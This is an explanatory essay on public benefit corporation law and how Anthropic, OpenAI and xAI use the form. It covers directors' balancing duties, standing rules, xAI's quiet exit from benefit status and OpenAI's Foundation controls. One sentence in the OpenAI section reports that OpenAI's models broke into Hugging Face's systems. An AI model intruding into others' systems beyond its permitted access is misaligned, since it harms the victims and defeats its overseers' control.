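# Public benefit corporations as a governance structure for AI labs

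## What a public benefit corporation is and why AI labs chose the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to the public, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Like other companies, it can raise money from investors, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange. Several developers of advanced AI have chosen this form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a PBC since its founding in 2021. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, reports that Elon Musk's xAI adopted Nevada's version in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024.

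Defenders of the public benefit corporation say it lets a lab choose safety over profit when the two conflict. That claim makes sense only when compared with the rules for an ordinary company.

### Whom directors answer to

Shareholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, the board picks the chief executive and oversees the managers, and the managers hire everyone else. The charter, which the founders file with the state, sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care is roughly to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty is to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

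In a post about its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that this arrangement gives stockholders influence over directors that the general public lacks. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises.

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary corporation must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interests. Lawyers call this rule shareholder primacy. One of its plainest statements came out of a dispute over Craigslist, the classified-advertising site.

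Craigslist was a for-profit Delaware corporation that its managers ran largely as a community service. It had about thirty-four employees, charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and made little effort to earn more. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, held most of the shares and controlled the board. In 2004 eBay bought the third shareholder's 28.4% stake in a deal that also paid Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. Three years later eBay launched a competing classifieds site in the United States. The two men asked eBay to sell its stake, and eBay refused.

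On January 1, 2008, they responded with three measures. The first was a rights plan, or "poison pill", which heavily dilutes a buyer whose holding passes a set limit. It stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling more than 14.99% of the company to any one buyer. The second was an offer of new shares. eBay declined the terms, and its stake fell to 24.9%. The third was staggered board elections, which meant eBay could no longer fill a seat by itself. eBay sued. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chandler, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, rescinded the pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand.

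Newmark and Buckmaster had said the pill would protect the site's public-service culture. They argued that after their deaths eBay might buy shares from their heirs and try to make as much money as possible from the site. Chandler found that they had really wanted to punish eBay for competing, and that they had made no serious attempt to show that the culture earned shareholders anything. He also held that directors may look after employees or a company's culture only if doing so eventually produces value for shareholders, so a policy that "admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the company could not justify a pill. The two men owed shareholders these duties because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken an outside investor's money.

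The court might well have struck down the poison pill on the finding about motive alone, so the case is perhaps weaker authority for shareholder primacy than its fame suggests. But the passage on the law is explicit and describes the problem a PBC is meant to solve.

### What the statute changes

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a company's charter to identify one or more specific public benefits. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the shareholders as such. The statute lists examples, from artistic to technological, and leaves the choice to the company. Section 365(a) sets out the balancing duty, which requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially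 affects, and the benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank the three or give a formula for weighing them.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that a conventional board may consider outsiders' interests only insofar as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests. A PBC's board considers outsiders' interests for their own sake. Section 365(b) also protects directors by treating their fiduciary duties as satisfied when a balancing decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". There is little law on whether anyone can hold a board to the balancing duty.

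A PBC is a legal form of corporation, while a "B Corp" is a company certified by a nonprofit called B Lab. To display the B Corp logo, a company completes a self-assessment and pays an annual fee. The certification has no legal force, and a PBC does not need it. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* traces the legal form back to the certification program. B Lab came to think certification was too weak, so it worked with lawyers on a model statute and lobbied the states to pass it. Maryland did so first, in 2010, and Delaware enacted its own version in 2013.

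Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC can distribute profits to shareholders. A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot distribute it this way, Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, explained to Engadget. The directors' duties also differ. When OpenAI proposed its PBC, the open letter Not For Private Gain objected that the directors would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission. They would have to balance the mission against two other considerations.

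### The labs' argument

Anthropic has made the fullest case for the form. Its argument starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction places on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public cannot. Anthropic argued that the larger the externalities are, the worse ordinary governance serves the people who bear them, and that AI may produce unprecedentedly large ones, including national security risks, economic disruption and even threats to humanity as a whole. Law and custom have not yet adapted to these effects, so a great deal depends on what the company's own board decides.

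The argument also assumes that safety can conflict with profit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that there is a clear economic advantage to time in the market with the best model. Yet the longer safety researchers can test a finished model, the more confident they can be that releasing it is safe. Suppose a lab has a model ready, a rival is about to launch, and the testers want three more months. The directors of an ordinary company would be under pressure to launch, because shareholders can vote them out and might sue them, and because directors who hold stock lose money by waiting.

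If the directors of a PBC delay a model because it may hurt people who will never be customers, they can say so, and the law accepts that as a proper reason. Israel said shareholders would find it harder to sue Anthropic's board for choosing safety over profit, but he described the form as giving directors "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success hardly conflict in most daily decisions, because safety research requires frontier models and building those models requires revenue. The governance structure is meant for extreme events.

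OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it added a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 it said it wanted a PBC because investors at the scale it needed required "conventional equity", as Engadget reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a "fully normal company" might raise money even more easily, but cited the mission as the reason not to become one, according to Fortune (2025). The form weakened shareholders' hold on the board at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI, where the nonprofit stayed in control, it brought investors closer to the usual terms. Variant suggests that any lab also has practical motives, since a mission in the charter makes a good impression on regulators and helps recruit researchers who worry about safety.

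The public benefits that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI named are all broad. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's, according to jeanne-s's online comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) "benefits all of humanity". The Decoder reported that xAI promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which could apply equally well to a company in any industry.

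### Would an ordinary board have been free anyway?

It is fair to doubt that careful directors needed a new legal form. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and leaves a decision alone if any rational business purpose explains it. Even Chandler, in the Craigslist case, wrote that under this rule the court will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture ultimately benefits shareholders. (He could be stricter about the pill because courts give takeover defenses a closer look.)

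So the board of an ordinary AI company could also hold its model back for three months. It could plausibly argue that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a shareholder who sued would probably lose. NYU Law's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) describes a standing disagreement over whether traditional corporate law gives businesses enough room to pursue social goals or special forms are necessary.

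The objection seems right about most of what a lab does, and Anthropic more or less concedes this in its remark about daily decisions. It is weaker where directors openly give up profit. Suppose that instead of delaying a lucrative model for three months, the board decides never to release it, because of a danger that falls almost entirely on outsiders. Suppose also that the board cannot honestly say shareholders will end up better off. An ordinary board must then either give a business reason it does not believe or put itself in the same position as Newmark and Buckmaster, whereas a PBC's board can give its real reason. It is hard to know how often this would matter in practice, since a good lawyer can find a business reason for nearly anything.

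The gap is clearer when someone wants to buy the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and judges examine the sale more closely than a routine decision. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) cites Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who gave Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

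That example depends heavily on the high price. Delaware lets a board resist a bid it reasonably considers too low, and Revlon applies only under certain conditions, so an ordinary board need not accept every high offer. But once the advisers had said that the bid exceeded the company's value, Twitter's directors had little basis for arguing that shareholders would be better off rejecting it. If Twitter had been a PBC with, say, open public debate as its named benefit, the directors could have weighed Musk's premium against the likely effect on users and on that debate. They could then have turned him down, accepted less from a buyer they trusted more, or sold to Musk anyway, and the statute would have protected any of these choices.

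Lawyers had expected the courts to take this view, and on July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery did so in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. It said that Revlon's duty to maximize shareholder value does not bind a PBC's directors, because it would contradict the balancing duty. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and was running out of cash. The company accepted a rescue deal from two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. The deal priced the shares at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote but did not get one. Shareholders with roughly 30% of the company sued, and the court dismissed their claims against the directors.

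Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling. It came at an early stage, on a complaint that conceded a lot, and an appeal may follow. The court also left open whether judges should review a PBC's sale under an adapted form of closer scrutiny. The complaint challenged only the search for better financing, so nobody had to show that the deal was good for students. A board that rejects a higher bid for the sake of its mission can now cite the ruling as supporting precedent, although the board in this case did not do that.

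All of this concerns what shareholders can sue over. Shareholders still elect a PBC's directors, and Anthropic wrote that the form does not by itself make directors accountable to anyone else or align their incentives with the public's, so it added a trust with power over board seats. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Gadinis argued that corporate form alone will not keep AI safe. His main evidence was OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Altman in November 2023. Those directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, which left them freer than the directors of any PBC, but Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in five days.

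## How weakly the law binds a company to its mission, and how xAI dropped the status

Critics of the public benefit corporation argue that the statute allows directors to serve the mission but does very little to require it. They consider PBC status a weak "mission lock", the term for a legal arrangement that makes it hard for owners or managers to abandon a company's stated mission. *Can Entity Law Cure* (2025) argues that benefit statutes let directors follow their consciences or not, as existing corporate law already did, while creating a false impression of reform.

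### A broad goal and a protected board

Delaware requires a PBC to name a "specific" public benefit but sets no test of how specific it must be. For *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2020) read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of the statements too vague and aspirational to matter legally, or even to serve as a reliable check on what the companies did.

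The AI labs' statements have the same problem. Suppose OpenAI releases a model that helps a few hackers and a great many doctors. The company could say the release benefits all of humanity, a critic could disagree, and nothing in the charter would let a judge decide who is right. A charter could instead forbid the release of any model that an outside laboratory has not tested for certain dangers, and a judge could easily tell whether the company had complied. But a rule written in 2021 might make little sense for the models of 2026, so a company can have honest reasons to keep the goal broad.

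Even a precise goal would be hard to enforce under section 365(b). The law firm Fenwick explains in its account of the MPower ruling that Delaware law distinguishes between what directors ought to do and the test a judge applies in deciding whether they did it. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance competing interests, but section 365(b) sets a very forgiving test for whether they have done so.

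Section 365(b) protects a board equally whether it chooses safety or profit. For example, a lab's safety team might warn that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. The directors could read the warning, question the team for an afternoon and still launch because a rival is a week ahead. The section would treat their duty as satisfied because they had informed themselves, had no conflicts of interest and made a choice that plenty of sensible people would have made. It would do the same if they had waited three months.

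Under section 365(c), owning stock does not alone give a PBC director a conflict of interest unless it would in an ordinary corporation, so directors can own a lot of stock and still count as disinterested. But a PBC's directors are supposed to weigh shareholders' gains against harm to other people, and a director with a large holding has a personal stake in the shareholders' gains. The rule makes more sense for an ordinary corporation, where directors are supposed to want what shareholders want.

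Even a shareholder who won would probably not collect damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. The most a plaintiff could realistically win is an order requiring the board to stop or to decide again.

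People affected by the company's conduct are in an even worse position, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. If a lab's model wrecks a hospital's network, the hospital may have another claim against the lab, but it cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly.

No court appears to have used the balancing duty to make a board do more for its stated benefit, although Delaware's statute dates from 2013. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) treats the MPower ruling as the Court of Chancery's first on PBCs, and the shareholders in that case were trying to protect their own money. The court relied on section 365(b) to dismiss every claim, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*. The lack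 of other cases seems more likely to result from lawyers reading section 365(b) and advising clients not to sue than from boards balancing conscientiously.

### Who gets a report and who can sue

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, supplies the facts, and assesses its own success. The company need not publish the statement, follow anyone else's standard or obtain outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. A lab could measure its progress by the number of safety papers it published, report a good year, and leave out a launch that its own testers had opposed.

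Publication matters less for a listed company, since anyone can buy a share and read the statement, but the public may never see an unlisted company's statement.

A shareholder who objects to the statement may not be able to sue, because section 367 limits standing, the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, without holding a minimum stake, according to Open Casebook. To enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

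At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), 2% of OpenAI is worth about $25 billion. Few investors could hold that much of one company, and those who do hardly need a lawsuit to get the board's attention. The 2% rule will apply until OpenAI goes public. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

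Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Two percent of the company would be worth $30 billion, but now that it is listed, shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price, and the number changes with the share price because the statute uses market value on the day of the suit. A pension fund could easily meet this minimum, and some early employees probably could too.

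Section 367 leaves in place the other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must generally have owned stock at the time of the decision in question. An advocacy group therefore could not buy $2 million of shares after a reckless launch and sue over it. It would have to buy them beforehand. Most people who hold that much of a company's stock also want the price to rise, which may make them reluctant to sue over its mission.

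### Leaving by majority vote

Shareholders can also remove these duties by voting to turn the company into an ordinary corporation. The Delaware General Assembly made this fairly difficult when it created the form in 2013, requiring approval from two-thirds of a PBC's shares. An existing company needed approval from 90% of its shares to become a PBC. In 2015 the state reduced that requirement to two-thirds, the figure that still appears in Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019).

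In 2020 Delaware repealed the special votes required to adopt or drop PBC status. A PBC now drops the status the same way any Delaware company changes its charter. The board proposes an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. The repeal made it easier for established companies to become PBCs, which may well have been worth doing, but it also made it easier to stop being one.

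The board's role gives the mission some protection because shareholders cannot amend the charter by themselves, but shareholders elect the board. An investment fund that wanted a lab to abandon its mission could campaign for its own board candidates and then put an amendment to a vote, which is expensive but fairly routine. Investors may not even need to amend the charter. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) warns that a company can give up its social goals in practice under investor pressure while keeping the legal status.

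Investors' behavior gives some indirect evidence of how tightly they expect PBC status to bind a company. In *The Future or Fancy*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied investment in PBCs and concluded that the form was gaining acceptance as capable of earning an acceptable return. They argued that PBC status may be only a secondary factor in venture capitalists' decisions. Investors would presumably care more if they thought the balancing duty would regularly cost them money. But they might also be unconcerned because they think a mission helps a company make money, so the finding fits the critics' view without proving it. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon expected investment in PBCs to stay mostly in small, young firms in the medium term, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since become very large exceptions.

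### xAI in Nevada

xAI used Nevada's version of the form, which Nevada calls a benefit corporation. In several respects it is stricter than Delaware's. The table sets the Delaware Code beside Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, chapter 78B of that state's law.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | At least one specific benefit | A general benefit to society and the environment; specific benefits are optional |
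| Directors' duty | Balance shareholders' interests, affected people's interests and the benefit | Consider a list of interests, with no required order of priority |
| Report | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders every year, and on the company's website |
| Outside standard | Only if the charter or bylaws require one | Required, but with no audit |
| Who can sue | Shareholders with 2%, or with $2 million of stock if that is less and the company is listed | The company, any director, a shareholder with 2% of a class, owners of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the articles or bylaws authorize |
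| Vote to leave | A majority of the voting shares | Two-thirds of every class, including nonvoting shares |

Published accounts disagree about whether Nevada's attorney general can sue. Chapter 78B allows only one kind of lawsuit over a company's failure to pursue its benefit, and does not list the attorney general among those who may bring it. A company could add the attorney general in its articles of incorporation (Nevada's term for the charter). The office may have other powers over Nevada companies, but it gets none from this chapter.

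The statute requires the company to assess itself in the yearly report against a standard that an independent body has developed, and it specifies that nobody has to audit or certify the result. The board must also state whether, in its own opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its benefit. The Decoder misleadingly wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance.

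Musk started xAI in 2023. The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* (2023) found xAI's benefit status in a Nevada filing from late November of that year. The company took the wording of its broad promise from the statute's definition of a general public benefit, which every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue.

By May 9, 2024, xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes a CNBC investigation, published in August 2025, that found the change in the records of Nevada's secretary of state. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time over its departure from its nonprofit origins. xAI did not announce the change, and in May 2025 a court filing by Musk's lawyer still described the company as a benefit corporation.

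xAI apparently never published a benefit report. Nevada gives a company 120 days from the end of its fiscal year, so if xAI used the calendar year, its first report fell due around the end of April 2024. The company had dropped the status by some ten days later. It may have owed the public only one report in its whole time as a benefit corporation. Any director could have sued over the missing report, as could a shareholder with 2% of a class of stock, but there is no sign that anyone did.

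The law also required holders of two-thirds of every class to approve the exit. That would be a serious obstacle in a company with thousands of independent shareholders, but xAI was a young private company with a dominant founder. Most of its investors had bought in because of him, and it evidently got the votes. A shareholder who objects when a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation can make the company buy back their shares at market value, but the chapter gives no matching right to a shareholder who objects when the company drops the status.

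In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. Any merger that ended xAI's benefit corporation status would have needed the same two-thirds vote, but xAI had already dropped the status by then.

The episode supports the critics, though perhaps less strongly than it first appears. It shows that a lab with few, friendly shareholders can drop benefit corporation status quietly, even under rules stricter than Delaware's. It is weak evidence of how easily a widely held company could do so. It is also hard to name a decision at xAI that the change made possible. This may be the more damaging point, because it suggests that the status had constrained the company very little.

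### What defenders reply

Many defenders would accept most of this but reply that the statute was meant to free directors like Craigslist's, not to bind them to a mission. Few people on either side would want a law that compelled the right balance, because judges would then have to decide in shareholder lawsuits when an AI model is safe enough to release.

This is a fair account of what the statute does, but it means that the status alone doesn't hold a lab to its mission. The statute's permission helps only if the directors already want to use it, and when investors replace those directors, the new board is equally free to put profit first.

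Defenders also have a case for limiting lawsuits. If one share were enough, a rival or a speculator betting against the stock could sue over every launch, and others could sue over every delay. AI labs constantly make contested decisions, so such suits could be a considerable nuisance. But section 365(b) already filters out weak suits, as the early dismissal in the MPower case showed. It is difficult to see why shareholders of an unlisted company should also need a 2% stake to sue when $2 million in stock is enough at a listed one. Giving them the same $2 million alternative would be a modest fix.

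A bolder change would let a state attorney general enforce the balancing duty. A public official has less reason than a speculator to bring nuisance suits, but perhaps more reason to bring political ones. A lab that had angered a governor might be sued over a defensible release. Delaware could also restore the two-thirds vote and require an annual public report. Nevada already has both rules, and xAI's experience suggests that they do little unless someone other than the company's owners can enforce them.

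Defenders' strongest answer is that the statute sets only a minimum. Delaware lets a company add stricter terms to its charter, such as yearly public reports, an outside standard, or liability for directors who fail to balance competing interests. The charter can require a larger vote to leave PBC status, and shareholders need the same vote to repeal that requirement. It can also give holders of a special class of stock a veto. In Nevada, a company can declare that one specific benefit takes priority over the other interests its directors consider.

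These options take effect only if the founders and investors who write the charter choose to restrain themselves, and each added restriction may make the next round of fundraising harder. A supermajority rule also does little when one side already has the supermajority, as xAI's owners did. A veto is stronger if its holder has no claim on the profits and does not answer to those who do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sought something of that kind and gave power over their boards to bodies other than the ordinary shareholders.

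## OpenAI: a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit

A charity has power over OpenAI's board and is older than the company it controls. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that would not need to earn a return. Donations were soon too small for their plans. In 2019 the directors moved the staff into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The subsidiary capped what investors and employees could earn, and any surplus was to go to the nonprofit.

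The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors and answered to no investor. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his doctoral student Idan Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that every investor was warned it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which by then owned 49% of the subsidiary, had a few minutes' warning.

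People still dispute why the board removed Altman. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns played at least some part, because some directors felt Altman was commercializing products too fast. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

Investors and senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back, but it named a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned. When a senior manager told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably a correct reading of the directors' duties. But the board gave in on November 22, and Altman returned. Only Adam D'Angelo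 kept his seat among the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

Investors had no vote over those directors. The directors lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them, and no charter can prevent that.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have turned the subsidiary into a PBC with no profit cap. The nonprofit would have been a large shareholder but would no longer have had control. OpenAI said it wanted conventional equity. More immediately, SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company.

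Critics, including the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter, did not want control to pass to directors who only had to balance the mission against other interests. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It told employees it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The change may not have been entirely voluntary, since the attorneys general would have had to approve the loss of control. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

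The recapitalization followed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the profit cap disappeared.

### What the Foundation holds

The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the stake and warrant together at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

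OpenAI presents the Foundation's equity stake as a way to align the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth. The stake also means that the Foundation, which is responsible for protecting the mission, loses money whenever it slows the company down.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which lets it appoint every director of the PBC and remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation picks the replacements. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

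Class N also gives the Foundation a veto over any change to the PBC's stated benefit, any sale of the company or its material assets, and the issue of almost any new stock with voting rights on directors. The board and a majority of shareholders can abandon the mission at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI they would also need the Foundation's written approval.

### The rule for safety decisions

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) departs from ordinary PBC law in its treatment of safety. It requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The charter does so, adds that directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and protects them from liability for complying.

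Suppose OpenAI's testers want three more months to test a finished model, and waiting would cost $3 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the lost sales against the danger, and the statute will protect almost any decision they make. OpenAI's directors may not consider the lost sales. At least on paper, this rule requires them to choose safety, which PBC status alone would only permit.

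The board could get around the rule in two ways. Because the mission is broad, a board that wanted to launch a model could argue that doing so serves the mission, since doctors and students need the model now or the revenue will pay for safety research. The board could also deny that the question concerns safety, which, as Bracy notes, the charter does not define. The California agreement makes that denial harder because it applies the rule to everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, since most AI projects raise some safety issue.

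The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. It belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions. The full terms of its authority are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell when it should have stepped in.

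### What the attorneys general required

Besides the rules on safety and control, OpenAI promised California several things:

- The Foundation will give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of the state.
- Members of a Foundation board committee will be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
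- The PBC will publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Directors who sit on both boards will take yearly training on their duties to each.
- Within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter will sit only on the Foundation's board.

Delaware secured advance notice of significant governance changes. It also required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the PBC's board.

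OpenAI met that last condition about seven weeks before the deadline. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings without a vote. His appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's wording. California's is less clear, because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and OpenAI had said that an existing director would move over. *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh review of the first year, still counts the requirement as met, "but just barely".

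The two states could demand all this because of the nonprofit. A charity has no shareholders to police it, so the law gives the job to a public official. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. An ordinary Delaware PBC has no comparable overseer, and only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue over the balancing duty.

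The leverage has limits. The agreement gives California notice of major changes but no veto. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change, and can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. He would presumably have to show that the Foundation had broken the agreement or betrayed its charitable purpose. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, which most of the Foundation's control depends on. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, the means or the political strength to police OpenAI well.

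### Whether the Foundation really controls the company

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory. The best evidence for his charge is the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards in July 2026. With Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom serve on both boards.

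The Foundation's main way to enforce the mission is to dismiss PBC directors who neglect it. Most of the Foundation directors who would make that decision also sit on the PBC board, so they would be judging themselves. According to Gioino's (2026) interview with Fried in *Harvard Law*, Altman selected the current board.

OpenAI responds that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit. The 2023 board was separate from investors but badly informed, and it learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Directors who attend the PBC's meetings at least know what it is doing. The overlap also matters less on safety, where directors must put the mission first on either board. It matters more on questions such as how fast to grow or whom to raise money from, where a PBC director may weigh profit but a Foundation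 director is supposed to serve the mission.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence that the Foundation wants a real check. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee with him on it seems more likely to stop a launch. But *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing as closer to public relations, since he arrived weeks after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard the Foundation's control is still unproven, since the nonprofit's board lost the one time it openly defied the company's management.

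### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter argue that the Foundation could do too much, whereas most critics fear it will do too little. They use the term "guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot replace guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards "benefiting humanity", so guardians may harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only one company that tried this arrangement before OpenAI, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

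When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave nine of eleven board seats to independent directors who would choose their own successors. The independent directors oversaw the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors opposed sales in the occupied Palestinian territories.

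At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

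Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman stayed while most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, prominent researchers whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded, later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter think the danger to investors remains after the recapitalization, because the guardians still control the company and their duties let them put profit second. They consider Anthropic's structure less risky for investors because a large enough majority of its shareholders can remove its guardians.

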